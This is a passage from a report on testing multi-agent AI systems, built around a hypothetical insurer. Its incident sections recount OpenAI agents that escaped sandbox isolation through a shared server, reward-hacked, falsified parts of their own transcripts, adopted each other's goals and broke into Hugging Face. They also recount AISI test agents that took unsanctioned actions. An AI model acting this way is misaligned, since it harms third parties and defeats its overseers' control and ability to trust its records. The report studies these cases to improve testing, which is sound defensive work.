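A sceptic could object that these are the most striking cases from a very large number, and that uneventful ones, such as an agent failing to find a file and moving on, go unreported. The AI Village team accepts part of this criticism. After the Hugging Face incident, it listed similar behaviour from its own records, but acknowledged that it had chosen the examples in hindsight and had more data than it could process.

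The Village now runs 27 agents in its main group. If each agent works one session a day on 250 days a year, the group completes 6,750 sessions a year. A behaviour that occurs in one session in a thousand would then appear about seven times a year, which is enough for a lively article and could easily lead readers to think the behaviour is normal.

Ordinary business systems also look quite different from these cases. The simple handoffs that Reid and colleagues heard about in mid-2026 left little room for miscommunication.

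The objection is a good reason not to infer from stories how often a behaviour occurs, but stories can still show that it is possible. If the insurer's safety case relies on agents dropping a false belief once a person corrects them, the four-day search is a counterexample, however many uneventful days surrounded it. The insurer would then need evidence that its own agents respond better to correction.

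Selective reporting can also hide failures. An agent's search for an imaginary mailing list attracts attention because it is funny and happened in public. An agent that underpays customers by £40 is less likely to be reported, because the error is dull and the company has little reason to publish it. The AI Village team also reported behaviour that did not fit its comparison. Its agents did not resort to desperate measures when given impossible goals such as reducing global suffering, perhaps because nobody rewarded them for success.

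Complete records reduce selection bias because researchers can analyse every edit on the wiki, not just the amusing ones. But the wiki itself attracted attention because something strange had happened there. An insurer can avoid both kinds of selection by deciding in advance what counts as a failure, drawing 200 claims at random each month and having staff read the full trace of each, even if the claim seemed to go well. The sample would probably miss a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, so staff would still have to follow up odd cases that customers report.

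## Investigated incidents: the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

Investigators can work backwards from the records of a serious failure to find out how it happened. The most thoroughly investigated failure of interacting agents began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing models. OpenAI expected each copy of a model to work alone, but the agents shared one server, used it to leave notes for each other, and by July were acting as a group. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

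Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the whole sequence of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focused on the agents' own records from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

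### Isolated agents with a shared server

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, and in most training and testing it intended the agents to have no contact with one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to an internal package server to keep them from downloading it directly from public sites. Many of the sandboxes used the same credential for that server.

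The agents could read from and write to this server, and they could see some of what other agents had left there. The first exchanges required no break-in, because the agents used the credential OpenAI had given them. An engineer who checked a single sandbox would have found no other agent in it, because the isolation failed only when many sandboxes ran at the same time.

This weakened the test results as well as the security. A developer can treat isolated runs as separate samples of the model's behaviour. Among 1,200 agents that can all write to one another, there are 719,400 pairs, and isolated runs give little information about how any of those pairs interact.

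The insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose it starts a fresh set of four agents for every claim. Its system diagram shows no link between claims, and its safety case assumes that no claim can affect another. But if every set can save files in the letter template folder, an agent waiting for a missing surveyor's report could leave a request there, and agents working on other claims could answer it.

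### Warning signs from May to July

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, helped in part by information from the board.

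OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems picked up several signs of this before the intrusion.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the server as a message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
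| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put the server out of action, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about |

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not recognise the board or its significance, although responders had found it a week earlier. The leaders treated the events as a security breach, repaired the server, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Anyone documenting the test environment from its design would have described the agents as isolated, which had been wrong since mid-May.

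Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change the models. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the board existed. On 8 July, its agents found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. According to Wijk and colleagues, this required only the permissions that agents needed to install packages. The model had probably learned to look for other channels.

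The main board began late that evening, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

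Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. It did not connect the breach with its agents until 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems.

### How the group behaved

The agents soon divided the work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also adopted conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

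Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents that had almost used up their budgets and press them to volunteer. One such agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." A test that scores each agent on its own task would count this agent as an ordinary failure and leave out its contribution to the group.

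Agents also treated other agents' behaviour as a reason to ignore limits. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Occasionally, agents restrained each other. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

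Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks, which they had obtained by cheating. Much of this effort came from their mistaken belief that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. They had read about this check in a public paper on the test, but OpenAI's version of the software did not include it, so they carried on for days without any gain in score. Even a perfect description of OpenAI's scoring software would not have helped anyone foresee this.

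### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Here the agents looked for answers or for weaknesses in the scoring instead of solving the problem. In some earlier training tasks, agents had probed the surrounding infrastructure for a shortcut and been rewarded for the result, which made them more likely to do so again.

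The evidence on persistence is unusually clear. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. A developer that used only tasks with known solutions would have seen very little of the behaviour. However, the figures do not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time, because agents work longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer used the board more often.

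OpenAI trains its models to delegate and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and it traces the unauthorised communication partly to this training. It believes that the behaviour generalised, so that agents without the tool looked for other ways to work together, and that training then rewarded some of these attempts. In one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so monitoring only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

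OpenAI also stresses that it had switched off its product safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, the usual instructions to stay within bounds, or a second model to review risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product Codex could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task by more than 99%.

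This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from OpenAI's ordinary products. But a large drop in each agent's tendency helps less when many agents run at once and any one of them can open a channel for the rest. Suppose 20,000 agents share a server, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the first note. About 20 of them would do so. If safeguards cut that chance a hundredfold, and the agents act independently until someone leaves a note, the probability that at least one agent does so is still

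1 − 0.99999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The insurer has only four agents per claim, but it may process 20,000 claims a year. It would also write its own instructions for the agents, so the result for Codex might not apply to its system.

Ordinary weak security is part of the explanation, since giving many workloads the same credential is a familiar mistake. But nobody could have predicted from the server's permissions that more than a thousand agents would use them to organise research projects and an attack.

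### Gaps in the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked at first with about 80 transcripts and later with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, the 285 transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

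The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the agent that probably wrote each of another six. They estimate that the transcripts include a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts break off early, and others have gaps where an agent's sandbox was reset. The agents also communicated in a few places outside the main board.

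The investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only after they had the larger set. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, always in small and obvious trials, but the investigators might have missed more careful ones. A trace is therefore good evidence only if the agents cannot alter it, so the insurer would need to record its traces with software that its agents cannot reach.

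Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It was one of the two models involved in the incident and ran roughly 5% of the agents, so it may share those agents' errors. The analysis tools missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled them but could not rule it out.

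The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and nobody could run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The explanation about multi-agent training therefore rests on OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note otherwise.

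The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis tools detected interest in the scoring in 97 and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. They classified the scoring as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other attempts for roughly 30%. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because most agents showed both interests and an AI model classified which was the main one.

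At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The cause is unknown, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The record therefore can't show how far the group would have gone otherwise.

### Similar behaviour in a British test

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

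One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, the developers' cyber filters were off and the task was hard. Faulty instructions in some runs also led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to break out to find a shared place to write.

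AISI's case makes it less likely that the behaviour at OpenAI came from something peculiar to that company's training, because another company's model produced most of the activity in AISI's case. It also rules out impossible tasks as the whole explanation, since agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The flash crash of 2010

Investigators have faced this kind of problem before, with much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, the US Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, then regained much of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction almost five months later.

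In their account, an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts, then rapidly traded them back and forth. Each program followed its own rule, so when this trading raised the volume, the selling program sold faster. If other programs' trades lift the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, a program with this rule doubles its sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Prices steadied after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

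The regulators had time-stamped trading records and a selling rule that could be stated in one sentence. Wijk and colleagues had no such rule and had to estimate when most of the agents' actions took place. Even with the trading records and the rule, the first explanation of the crash did not settle its cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and economists have disagreed about how much he mattered. Detailed records can establish the order of events without settling which of them were necessary.

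### Why an incident does not give a rate

The agents organised themselves even though they had separate tasks and no collaboration tool. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that this would not happen. The records also show a plausible path from a stuck agent to a note, then to a board, and then to an attack.

The incidents are less informative about which steps mattered most, because all four of OpenAI's contributing patterns were present at once. Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they say it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

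An incident is weakest as evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests but withheld the exact number. The 1,200 that used the board would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 1.3% of 90,000. Neither figure is the chance that an agent in another system would behave this way. Most of the 1,200 found a board that others had already started, so their decisions were not independent. AISI observed the behaviour in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but these were not all independent either, since some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

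OpenAI calls its incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. This seems fair for the attack on Hugging Face, which has no close parallel in scale. It is less convincing for the improvised communication. OpenAI's agents had been using it since May, it appeared on a German wiki in June, and AISI then found it with a different company's model. The insurer could reasonably treat an organised break-in by its claims agents as unlikely, but it should not assume that agents will write in a shared folder only if told to.

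## Testing methods and what each leaves uncovered

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated through a package server that was meant only to supply software. A company testing a multi-agent system therefore has to start by finding out what its agents share.

### Mapping links and shared components

Engineers can map a system by listing every agent, tool and shared component, and recording which agents can write to each one and which can read from it. Two agents are linked if one can write somewhere the other can read, even if nobody intended the link. The insurer's map would show three handoffs, as well as the claims file, the payment credential and the letter template folder.

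*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) maps agents and tools as points, joined by lines for delegation, permitted tool use and restricted tool use. It measures how many of the agents and how many of each kind of line a set of tests has reached. Task success is a poor substitute for this measure, because a team of agents can complete every test task without using some of the lines.

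*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points in agent software where a language model's output determines which branch the code takes. Of 98 branch conditions that control how agents are orchestrated, the software's own tests tried every outcome of only 14 and left 62 uncovered. Conditions that depend on an agent's accumulated context were also hard to cover, because a tester has to recreate the history that leads to them.

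A map based on design documents contains only the links the designers know about. To look for others, engineers can use each agent's permissions to run a script that writes a unique marker everywhere it can, then search for that marker in everything the other agents can read. This would probably have exposed the package server at OpenAI. The test would not find a route that an agent opens by breaking into something, or an indirect effect such as one agent using up the bank's request limit. The base model also needs its own entry on the map, because it links agents even when none of them writes anything.

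### Running the assembled system

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise companies to put all the agents and their infrastructure in a sandbox, configured as they will be in use, and let them interact over many rounds. The insurer would use the real prompts and permissions, simulate the bank and the customers, and let the claims file fill up over several simulated weeks. Such a run can reveal loops, misread handoffs and habits that develop slowly in the file.

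According to Reid and colleagues (2025), rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. They suggest rewording prompts, without changing the meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

A sandbox run misses failures that depend on anything the sandbox lacks. A more detailed simulation may look more realistic in general but be harder to match to a particular workplace. Reid and colleagues suggest compensating by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 0.4% of simulated claims go wrong and the insurer chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 2%. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement, and the method cannot account for failures that never occurred in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero.

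The insurer can also compare the team with a single agent that has all the documents, as researchers do in simulations, but the overall scores may not show which failures come from interaction. Suppose the single agent settles 475 of 500 claims correctly and the team settles 470. The scores differ by only five claims, but the team may have failed on 20 that the single agent got right and succeeded on 15 that it got wrong. Staff should rerun each of those 20 claims a few times to rule out bad luck, then read the traces.

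Comparing the team with a single agent can't reveal mistakes that both make, and it misses any harm the score doesn't measure. For example, if the booking agent tells a plumber about a customer's hospital stay, the claim still counts as correctly settled.

### Injecting faults

Engineers use fault injection to create conditions that are too rare to wait for. Software intercepts a message, a tool result or a memory entry, changes or removes it, and records what the agents do next. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one form of this, chaos engineering, to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its own running service to check that the rest would keep working. The benchmark tests language-model agents in a similar way, using sets of faults that imitate failures in production.

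Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults between agents that were working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair. Their software intercepted each message before the next agent read it, then dropped it, delayed it, replaced it with an old one, altered its meaning or cut out part of its content. Of 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. That figure includes some tasks that the agents would have failed anyway, and runs in which the answer was right but the evidence for it had gone missing.

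The most useful result for a tester is about silent failures, which give no sign when they happen. They made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records. The rate was 76.2% when a message arrived in good order but with some of its content missing, and zero when the final evidence message never arrived. An insurer that relies on error logs would notice if an assessment never arrived, but could easily miss that one had arrived without the words "subject to survey".

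The team's layout strongly affected how often runs with faults succeeded. The rate was 3.3% when the agents worked in a single line and 53.0% when a second route also carried the evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. The test design kept the fault off the second route, so the comparison measures how much an unaffected route helps. In a follow-up test with the fault on every route, none of 18 runs succeeded.

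The second route also hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the single line and 16.6% with the extra route. Because it prevented many of the obvious failures, silent ones rose from 18.6% to 51.6% of all failures. A company that added such a route would see far fewer errors and might relax, even though a larger share of the remaining ones would be hard to notice.

Different faults also need different protection. In a smaller experiment, resending lost messages and discarding duplicates recovered 72 of 106 failed runs. Checking the content of messages, and refetching information that was missing or inconsistent, recovered the other 34 and none of the 72. In another experiment, teams with two routes completed every task, but in 97.2% of runs an agent had accepted faulty evidence. A test that scored only the final outcome would have missed this.

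Fault injection studies measure how systems cope with faults that researchers chose. They do not show what share of naturally occurring failures fault injection would find.

Fault-injection results are also easy to misread. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 runs with single agents in simulated shops and airlines. In one test, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it has not. The agent might look at the unchanged booking before it tells the customer that the change was made, afterwards, or never. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. It would be wrong to say that agents ignored contrary evidence in the other 27. Automated analysis of the traces could detect whether an agent had relied on the false information,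 but it did not reliably find the step where this began.

If the insurer plants a false "payment failed" message and the payment agent resubmits the claim, the engineers need to record whether the agent had already seen the bank balance. If it had, it misjudged the evidence. If not, it needs a step that checks the balance before resubmitting.

Tools for injecting faults into memory are less developed. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, calls to models and calls to other tools, but in August 2026 its developers were still working on memory and coordination faults. The insurer's agents affect each other largely through the claims file, so its engineers might have to write the code for injecting memory faults themselves.

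A good test also measures how far a fault spreads. In an example from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads the figure "105K units" and other agents act on its forecast. The testers add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and shipping, then time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to that figure.

### Ten settings and 59,049 combinations

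Some failures occur only when several conditions hold at once. The insurer might identify ten settings of its system and its surroundings that could matter, each with three possible values.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Base model | Current version; next version; another company's model for the reviewer |
| Handoffs | Prose; fixed fields; fixed fields with a note |
| Agents' memory | Cleared after each claim; cleared nightly; kept |
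| Reviewer reads | Assessor's notes; notes and policy; all documents |
| £5,000 limit applies to | Each request; each claim; each customer |
| Retry after a timeout | None; with the same key; with a new key |
| Bank's reply | Confirms; refuses; confirmation lost |
| Claimant | Person using the form; person sending an email; AI assistant |
| Claims in progress | 1; 10; 100 |
| Claims file | Empty; correct entries; one false note |

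A system with ten settings, each with three possible values, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small group of values, such as every pair, instead of every full combination. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair of settings has nine possible pairs of values, which makes 405 in total. One test covers 45 of them, so a few well-chosen tests can cover them all.

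Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. Tables by Colbourn and colleagues (2010) list the smallest such array for the insurer's case as having either 13 or 14 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) established that the minimum is 14. Fourteen tests chosen at random would miss about 78 of the 405 pairs on average.

Engineers can use ready-made arrays published by NIST or generate these arrays with one of the programs listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). According to *SeqTG* (2026), testing in pairs is popular in industry because a small number of tests finds many faults, but that reputation comes from conventional software. *SeqTG* also found that two standard programs used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs. A team that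 skips those tests to save time could miss faults, because pairs that are hard to cover are not necessarily safer.

Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss the £8,000 payment. The failure occurs only when a confirmation is lost, the retry uses a new key (the label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request) and the limit applies to each request separately. Together, the three tests below include every pair of those values, but none produces the failure.

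| Bank's reply | Retry | Limit applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | New key | Each claim | The limit blocks the second payment |
| Confirmation lost | Same key | Each request | The bank ignores the repeat |
| Confirms | New key | Each request | The agent has no reason to retry |

The insurer can calculate how many three-setting combinations the 14 tests miss. Ten settings have 3,240 possible combinations of values for three settings, and each test covers 120 of them. Fourteen tests therefore cover at most 1,680 and miss at least 1,560, or 48%. The tables by Colbourn and colleagues show how many tests wider coverage would need. Where they give only bounds on the smallest number of tests, the last column shows a range.

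| What the tests cover | Number of groups | Smallest set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 405 | 14 |
| Every three values | 3,240 | 39–45 |
| Every four values | 17,010 | 117–159 |
| Every full combination | 59,049 | 59,049 |

The results of Zhou and colleagues are a good reason to test combinations of at least three values, because the harm depended on the fault, the layout and the task together. When the final evidence message was lost on administrative web tasks, teams with two routes still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time, while teams with other layouts never did. On shopping tasks, even the teams with two routes succeeded at most 53.3% of the time.

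The insurer can run all 45 tests, but running each one once is not enough. Even with all three dangerous values in place, the payment agent might resubmit the claim in only one run in five and ask a person in the others. A single run would miss the failure 80% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 11% of the time. Running each test ten times takes 450 runs.

The method covers only the settings and values on the list. Three values can't represent everything a customer might write, so even testing all 59,049 combinations could miss a failure that depends on a phrase in an email.

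### Red-teaming the whole system

A red team can create any condition that a customer, an attacker or an accident might cause. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents contradictory goals, withholding information from one of them, adding a malfunctioning agent and making tools fail occasionally. Against the insurer, a red team might claim for one burst pipe under two policies, hide an instruction in a surveyor's report, or connect an AI assistant that answers every message with another question.

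Red-teaming is better than repeated normal runs at finding rare failures. Two claims from the same address might arrive within the same minute only once in several years, but a red team can arrange it in an afternoon. Reid and colleagues recommend that the team be independent of the developers or have its own incentives, because developers have deadlines and a successful attack delays their work.

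Red-team attacks also need to last as long as real tasks do. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites research in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. It also cites evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows, so a red team that stops after one message will underestimate the risk.

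A successful red team exercise shows the insurer that a failure is possible and how to cause it, but not how often it would happen without a deliberate attempt. If the team finds nothing, the insurer knows only that these people did not find a failure with the time and ideas they had.

### Model-based judges

These methods produce far more traces than staff can read, so companies often use another language model as a judge. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may defer to the agents it evaluates or make the same errors they do. If the assessor and the reviewer misread a clause about slow leaks because they run on the same base model, a judge on that model will probably misread it too and mark the claim as correct. The test results will then omit the mistakes the reviewer missed.

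The usual safeguard is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of traces, and to repeat the comparison whenever the judge, the agents' models, the tasks or the links between agents change. Overall agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 traces contain a failure, a judge that approves every trace will agree with people 98% of the time. The insurer should count how many of the 20 the judge finds, and should include in the sample real mistakes that got past its reviewer.

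A judge from a different model family would share fewer of the agents' errors, though still some. Where possible, the insurer can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to add up the payments on each claim or to compare bank details with those on the policy. Engineers should also keep the judge's scores out of any training for the agents. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, the agents may adapt to the judge's weaknesses instead of getting better at the work.

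### Designs that leave less to test

The insurer can also change the system so that there is less to test. Suppose it uses ordinary software to require fixed fields in all handoffs, use the same key for every retry, and apply the £5,000 limit to each claim, counting payments whose outcome is unknown. Seven settings remain, with 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. At ten minutes a run, trying each combination once would take about 15 days on one machine, compared with 410 days for the original 59,049.

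The number of tests needed to cover every combination of three values falls only slightly, from 39–45 to 36–40. The main gains are that the insurer can now try every combination on its list and that the software excludes the £8,000 payment. Engineers still have to test or prove that the software enforces the rules, but that is much easier than predicting what a language model will do.

Structured handoffs let software reject a record with an empty field. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues where messages had lost some of their content, checking the evidence and fetching it again when necessary raised success from 55.6% to 100%. However, some claims don't fit the form, such as one for a leak that damages two flats under different policies. A free-text note would solve that, but it would bring back some of the behaviour that the fixed fields had removed.

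Reid and colleagues also recommend **narrowing authority at each delegation**. If the assessor starts a sub-agent to book a surveyor, it could pass on permission only to book one visit for up to £150. Testers would then not need to examine what the sub-agent might do with the customer's bank details. But if the surveyor has to return with different equipment, the sub-agent must stop and ask for permission to book a second visit. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents that passed on permissions themselves often narrowed them so far that the work could not be finished.

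**Limits on the number of agents** greatly reduce the possible routes between them. If each of the insurer's four agents can start two sub-agents, and each of those can start two more, there may be 28 agents with 756 routes from one to another. A cap of six agents leaves 30 routes. **Limits on agents' lifetime** also help. If every agent shuts down after an hour, a one-hour test can cover its whole life, although anything it wrote in the claims file will remain. Both limits would be inconvenient after a hard frost, when hundreds of customers report burst pipes on the same morning.

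With separate credentials, only the payment agent's key works at the bank. The insurer then has to test payments by one agent instead of four, and its records show which agent acted. But the insurer also has more keys to manage, and nobody gets paid while the payment agent is out of service.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that companies often restrict agents so much that a conventional risk assessment can cover everything they might do, which leaves the agents suited only to narrow, procedural tasks. Sometimes that is fine, and their report advises companies to consider a fixed workflow when a task doesn't need an agent. For broader work, they raise the possibility of approving an agent's plans one by one, or of building up evidence over time, as an employer does with an apprentice. Neither is an established method, and an AI system, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for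 what it does.

### From the sandbox to a pilot

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe four stages of release: simplified simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a limited pilot with real work and extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. Developers use each stage to check what the previous one seemed to show. If the insurer finds wrong payments on 0.2% of claims in the sandbox and 1% in the pilot, it should find out why the rates differ before going further. The 2026 report advises starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as confidence grows.

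The reasoning is sensible because a failure at an early stage harms fewer people. Both reports offer guidance, but neither measures how many failures each stage catches.

A pilot can make a system look better than it is. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision during a pilot may hide problems between agents, which return once people supervise less. If staff at the insurer correct a muddled handoff and approve the payment, the claim counts as a success. The insurer should therefore record what the agents proposed before anyone changed it, and withdraw the extra supervision in steps.

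The staff who review approval requests also need testing. The 2026 report suggests adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch at their normal workload. Even an attentive reviewer may be too late, however. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the steps before a request for approval may already contain a violation.

A small pilot also contains few interactions between claims. At 20,000 claims a year, the insurer handles about 80 each working day, which form 3,160 pairs. A pilot that takes a tenth of them has 8 claims a day and 28 pairs, less than 1% of the normal number. Running the pilot at full volume on one day in ten would involve the same number of claims but about 11 times as many same-day pairs. It would also put more customers at risk on that day, so it should come late in the pilot.

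### Monitoring and retesting

Agents can start to behave differently after release even if nobody changes the code. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing an agent's recent actions with a reference period. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the recent share of each kind of action and qᵢ is its share in the reference period. D is zero when the two periods match.

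Suppose the insurer's reviewer normally approves 90% of claims, returns 8% to the assessor and stops 2%. In one week with 400 claims, it approves 97%, returns 2.5% and stops 0.5%. Then

D = 0.97 ln(0.97/0.90) + 0.025 ln(0.025/0.08) + 0.005 ln(0.005/0.02) ≈ 0.037.

With 400 independent claims, D would exceed about 0.012 by chance in only one week in a hundred, so the insurer should investigate. The reviewer may have begun to approve everything, or customers may have sent in more straightforward claims.

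This kind of monitor misses a fault that was present from the first day, because the fault forms part of the reference period and never looks like a change. It also misses a single £8,000 payment among 400 claims, which barely alters the shares. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system on real data. Their design lets the software tighten limits automatically but never loosen them. This is cautious, but a series of false alarms could leave the insurer refusing valid claims.

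Kaptein and colleagues propose catching rare events with rules that check each action against everything that led up to it, across all the agents involved. The payment register applies one such rule by counting earlier payments whose outcome is unknown. But someone has to think of each rule, so this method shares the main weakness of fault injection.

The insurer should also decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Reasonable triggers include a change to any model, prompt, tool, permission or link, a drift alarm, a serious incident, and a rise in the share of claims from AI assistants above the one in ten assumed in the safety case. The map helps engineers choose which tests to repeat. A new field in the surveyor's report affects a few links, while a new base model affects them all. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, warns that an agent can behave very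 differently on another model. It combines five kinds of test coverage into one score, which is zero if the score for models is zero.

### A test plan for the insurer

The plan below puts the design changes early because they reduce the work in later steps. The insurer can copy the right-hand column into its safety case as a list of unresolved doubts.

| Step | What the insurer does | What remains open |
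|---|---|---|
| 1. Map | Lists what each agent can read and write, then searches for hidden links with markers | Routes that an agent opens by breaking in; indirect effects |
| 2. Simplify | Adopts fixed fields, separate credentials, a payment register and a cap of six agents | Claims that do not fit the form; the meaning of any free text |
| 3. Compare | Gives 500 settled claims to one agent and to the team | Mistakes that both make; harm that the score leaves out |
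| 4. Assemble | Runs the whole system for six simulated weeks without resetting the claims file | Slower changes; the behaviour of real customers |
| 5. Combine | Runs 40 tests that cover every three values of the remaining seven settings, ten times each | Failures that need four values, or a value not on the list |
| 6. Inject faults | Loses, shortens and alters messages, file entries and bank replies | Faults that nobody thought of; several faults at once |
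| 7. Attack | Gives an independent red team two weeks | How often the failures would occur; attacks the team did not try |
| 8. Check the judge | Uses code where possible, a judge from another model family elsewhere, and staff for a sample | Mistakes that the judge and the staff both miss |
| 9. Pilot | Starts with a tenth of claims and full supervision, then tries full-volume days with less | Rare failures; a winter surge in claims |
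| 10. Monitor | Checks for drift weekly, blocks known dangerous sequences and retests after set triggers | Faults present from the start; harm done before an alarm |

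## How much a clean set of tests can show

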